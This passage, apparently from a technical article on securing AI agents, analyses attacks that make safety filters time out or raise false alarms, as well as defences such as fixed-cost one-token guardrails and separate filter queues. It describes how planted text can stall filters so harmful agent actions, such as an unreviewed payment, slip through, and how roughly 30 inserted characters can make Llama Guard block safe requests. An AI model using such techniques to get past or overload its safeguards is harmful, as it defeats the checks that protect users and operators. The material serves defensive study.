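| Attack, unfinished checks allow the action | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds |
| Attack, unfinished checks block the action | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds |

Allowing the action kept the agent working but left it unprotected. In one task, 10 checks timed out over 11 steps, and the agent entered payment details and placed an order without review. In a separate test with several agents, a filter used up its token allowance and let through malicious content it would normally block.

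Blocking actions when the filter timed out caused the denial of service the attacker wanted. The filter timed out on 34 of 55 actions, and the agent could take none of those 34. The average step also took longer than it did with no time limit, perhaps because the agent kept retrying after each block. Ten tasks are too few to conclude much from the difference between three and five completed, but blocking that many actions would make almost any agent useless.

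Which choice is better depends on the action. Suppose blocking a legitimate action costs *B*, allowing a harmful one costs *H*, and a share *h* of the timed-out actions are harmful. Allowing them is cheaper only if

*h* · *H* < (1 − *h*) · *B*

If *B* is $1 and *H* is $1,000, *h* has to be below about 0.1%. An operator can't estimate *h* from normal traffic, because an attacker who can cause a time-out can also make a harmful action coincide with it. The operator should therefore block payments, deletions and messages to outsiders by default. Opening another web page may have such a small *H* that allowing it makes sense.

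In the Lisbon booking, an agent whose filter had timed out could continue to compare hotels but not pay for one. It could also discard the last page it read and try another, since that page may have caused the delay. An honest hotel would lose a booking if a stranger had planted the text in its reviews, but the manager would still get a room.

The usual alternative is to ask a person, which suits rare time-outs on important actions. But an attacker who can cause dozens of time-outs can also overwhelm the user with approval requests, and people approve most of those without much thought.

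### Provoking false positives

An attacker can deny service by making a filter block safe requests, without slowing it down. When Zhang, Xiong and Mao inserted about 30 characters of text into safe requests, Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 97% of them. That attack used knowledge of the filter's internals, but one that used only the filter's answers worked about 85% of the time when the text was at the beginning or end of the request.

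GPT-4o was much harder to fool and refused at most 15.5% of the safe requests. The newest of three Llama Guard versions was the most vulnerable. Its developers may have made it better at catching harmful requests without testing whether an attacker could provoke false alarms.

The attacker has to get text that triggers the filter into someone else's requests, for example by tampering with a saved template on the victim's computer. Anyone who can do that could often do something worse. The attack is more practical against agents, because they routinely take in text from strangers that the filter then checks. An obvious injection in that text is enough to make AgentArmor stop the whole task.

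Text in a company's own files can have a similar effect. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single "blocker" document in a database can make a system that retrieves from it refuse to answer a particular question. The documents produced by its main new method were easy to detect, and the paper left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two existing defences against inserted text that causes false positives. One randomly changes parts of the request to try to break the inserted text, and the other adds text designed to counteract it. Both made the attack less successful, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones, even when there was no attack. The researchers also recommend that users who notice many failed requests inspect what their software is sending, which is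 sensible because the inserted text is visible in the full request.

### Keeping the filter's cost fixed

The most direct way to keep a filter from stalling is to use one that can't reason for long. Uber's *Persona Guardrail* uses a language model that writes a single token, "allow" or "block". Planted text can't lengthen this output, though it can still change the verdict. Most of the computation goes into reading the input, so the engineers also reject inputs over a set length before they reach the main processors.

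In load tests on one processor, 90% of checks took no more than about 61 milliseconds, even at 50 requests per second. The slowest 1% took longer than the target of 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 requests per second. The filter is this fast partly because about 93% of each input is the same instructions and rules, which the system processes once and reuses.

The length limit rejects 2.1% of real traffic, about 40 times the share that Anthropic's probe-based jailbreak filter flags. An attacker could get an item rejected by making it too long, but rejecting it would use almost no computing power and wouldn't delay anyone else. An agent that reads long documents would need a higher limit, or a way to check them in sections.

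A filter that answers in one token also can't reason through a difficult case. On a public test set, Uber's best configuration approved 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and blocked 3.6% of legitimate ones. In live use, the company reports that these error rates are below 2% and 1%. These are good results, but the filter checks only users' requests and the agent's final replies, not the actions the agent takes in between, where reasoning would help a filter most.

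A cascade can reserve slow reasoning for the actions that need it. An injection classifier did not flag the text that Zhou and colleagues tested, so that text might never reach the slow stage. An attacker could add something obviously suspicious to send it there, but the first check could block the most blatant cases outright. The slow stage would still need a time limit, though far fewer actions would go through it. Probes also limit the extra work, because they add a fixed and very small amount per token.

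Giving each of the four workers its own filter, with a separate queue, would protect uninvolved agents because a stalled check would delay only the worker that read the poisoned document. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the cause of the waiting. The operator would have to pay for filter capacity that is often idle, or let workers borrow it provided they return it when others need it.

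The queues would also need separate memory. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* raised use of the processors' working memory for active requests from below 1% to between 35% and 74%, which slowed unrelated work on the same machines. A filter with its own queue but shared memory could be slowed in the same way. In another arrangement that Zhou and colleagues tested, one agent passed a poisoned document to three others. If each agent had its own queue for the filter, this would have clogged three queues at once. Giving each customer or task a fixed share of the filter's time would contain that attack better than giving each agent its own queue.
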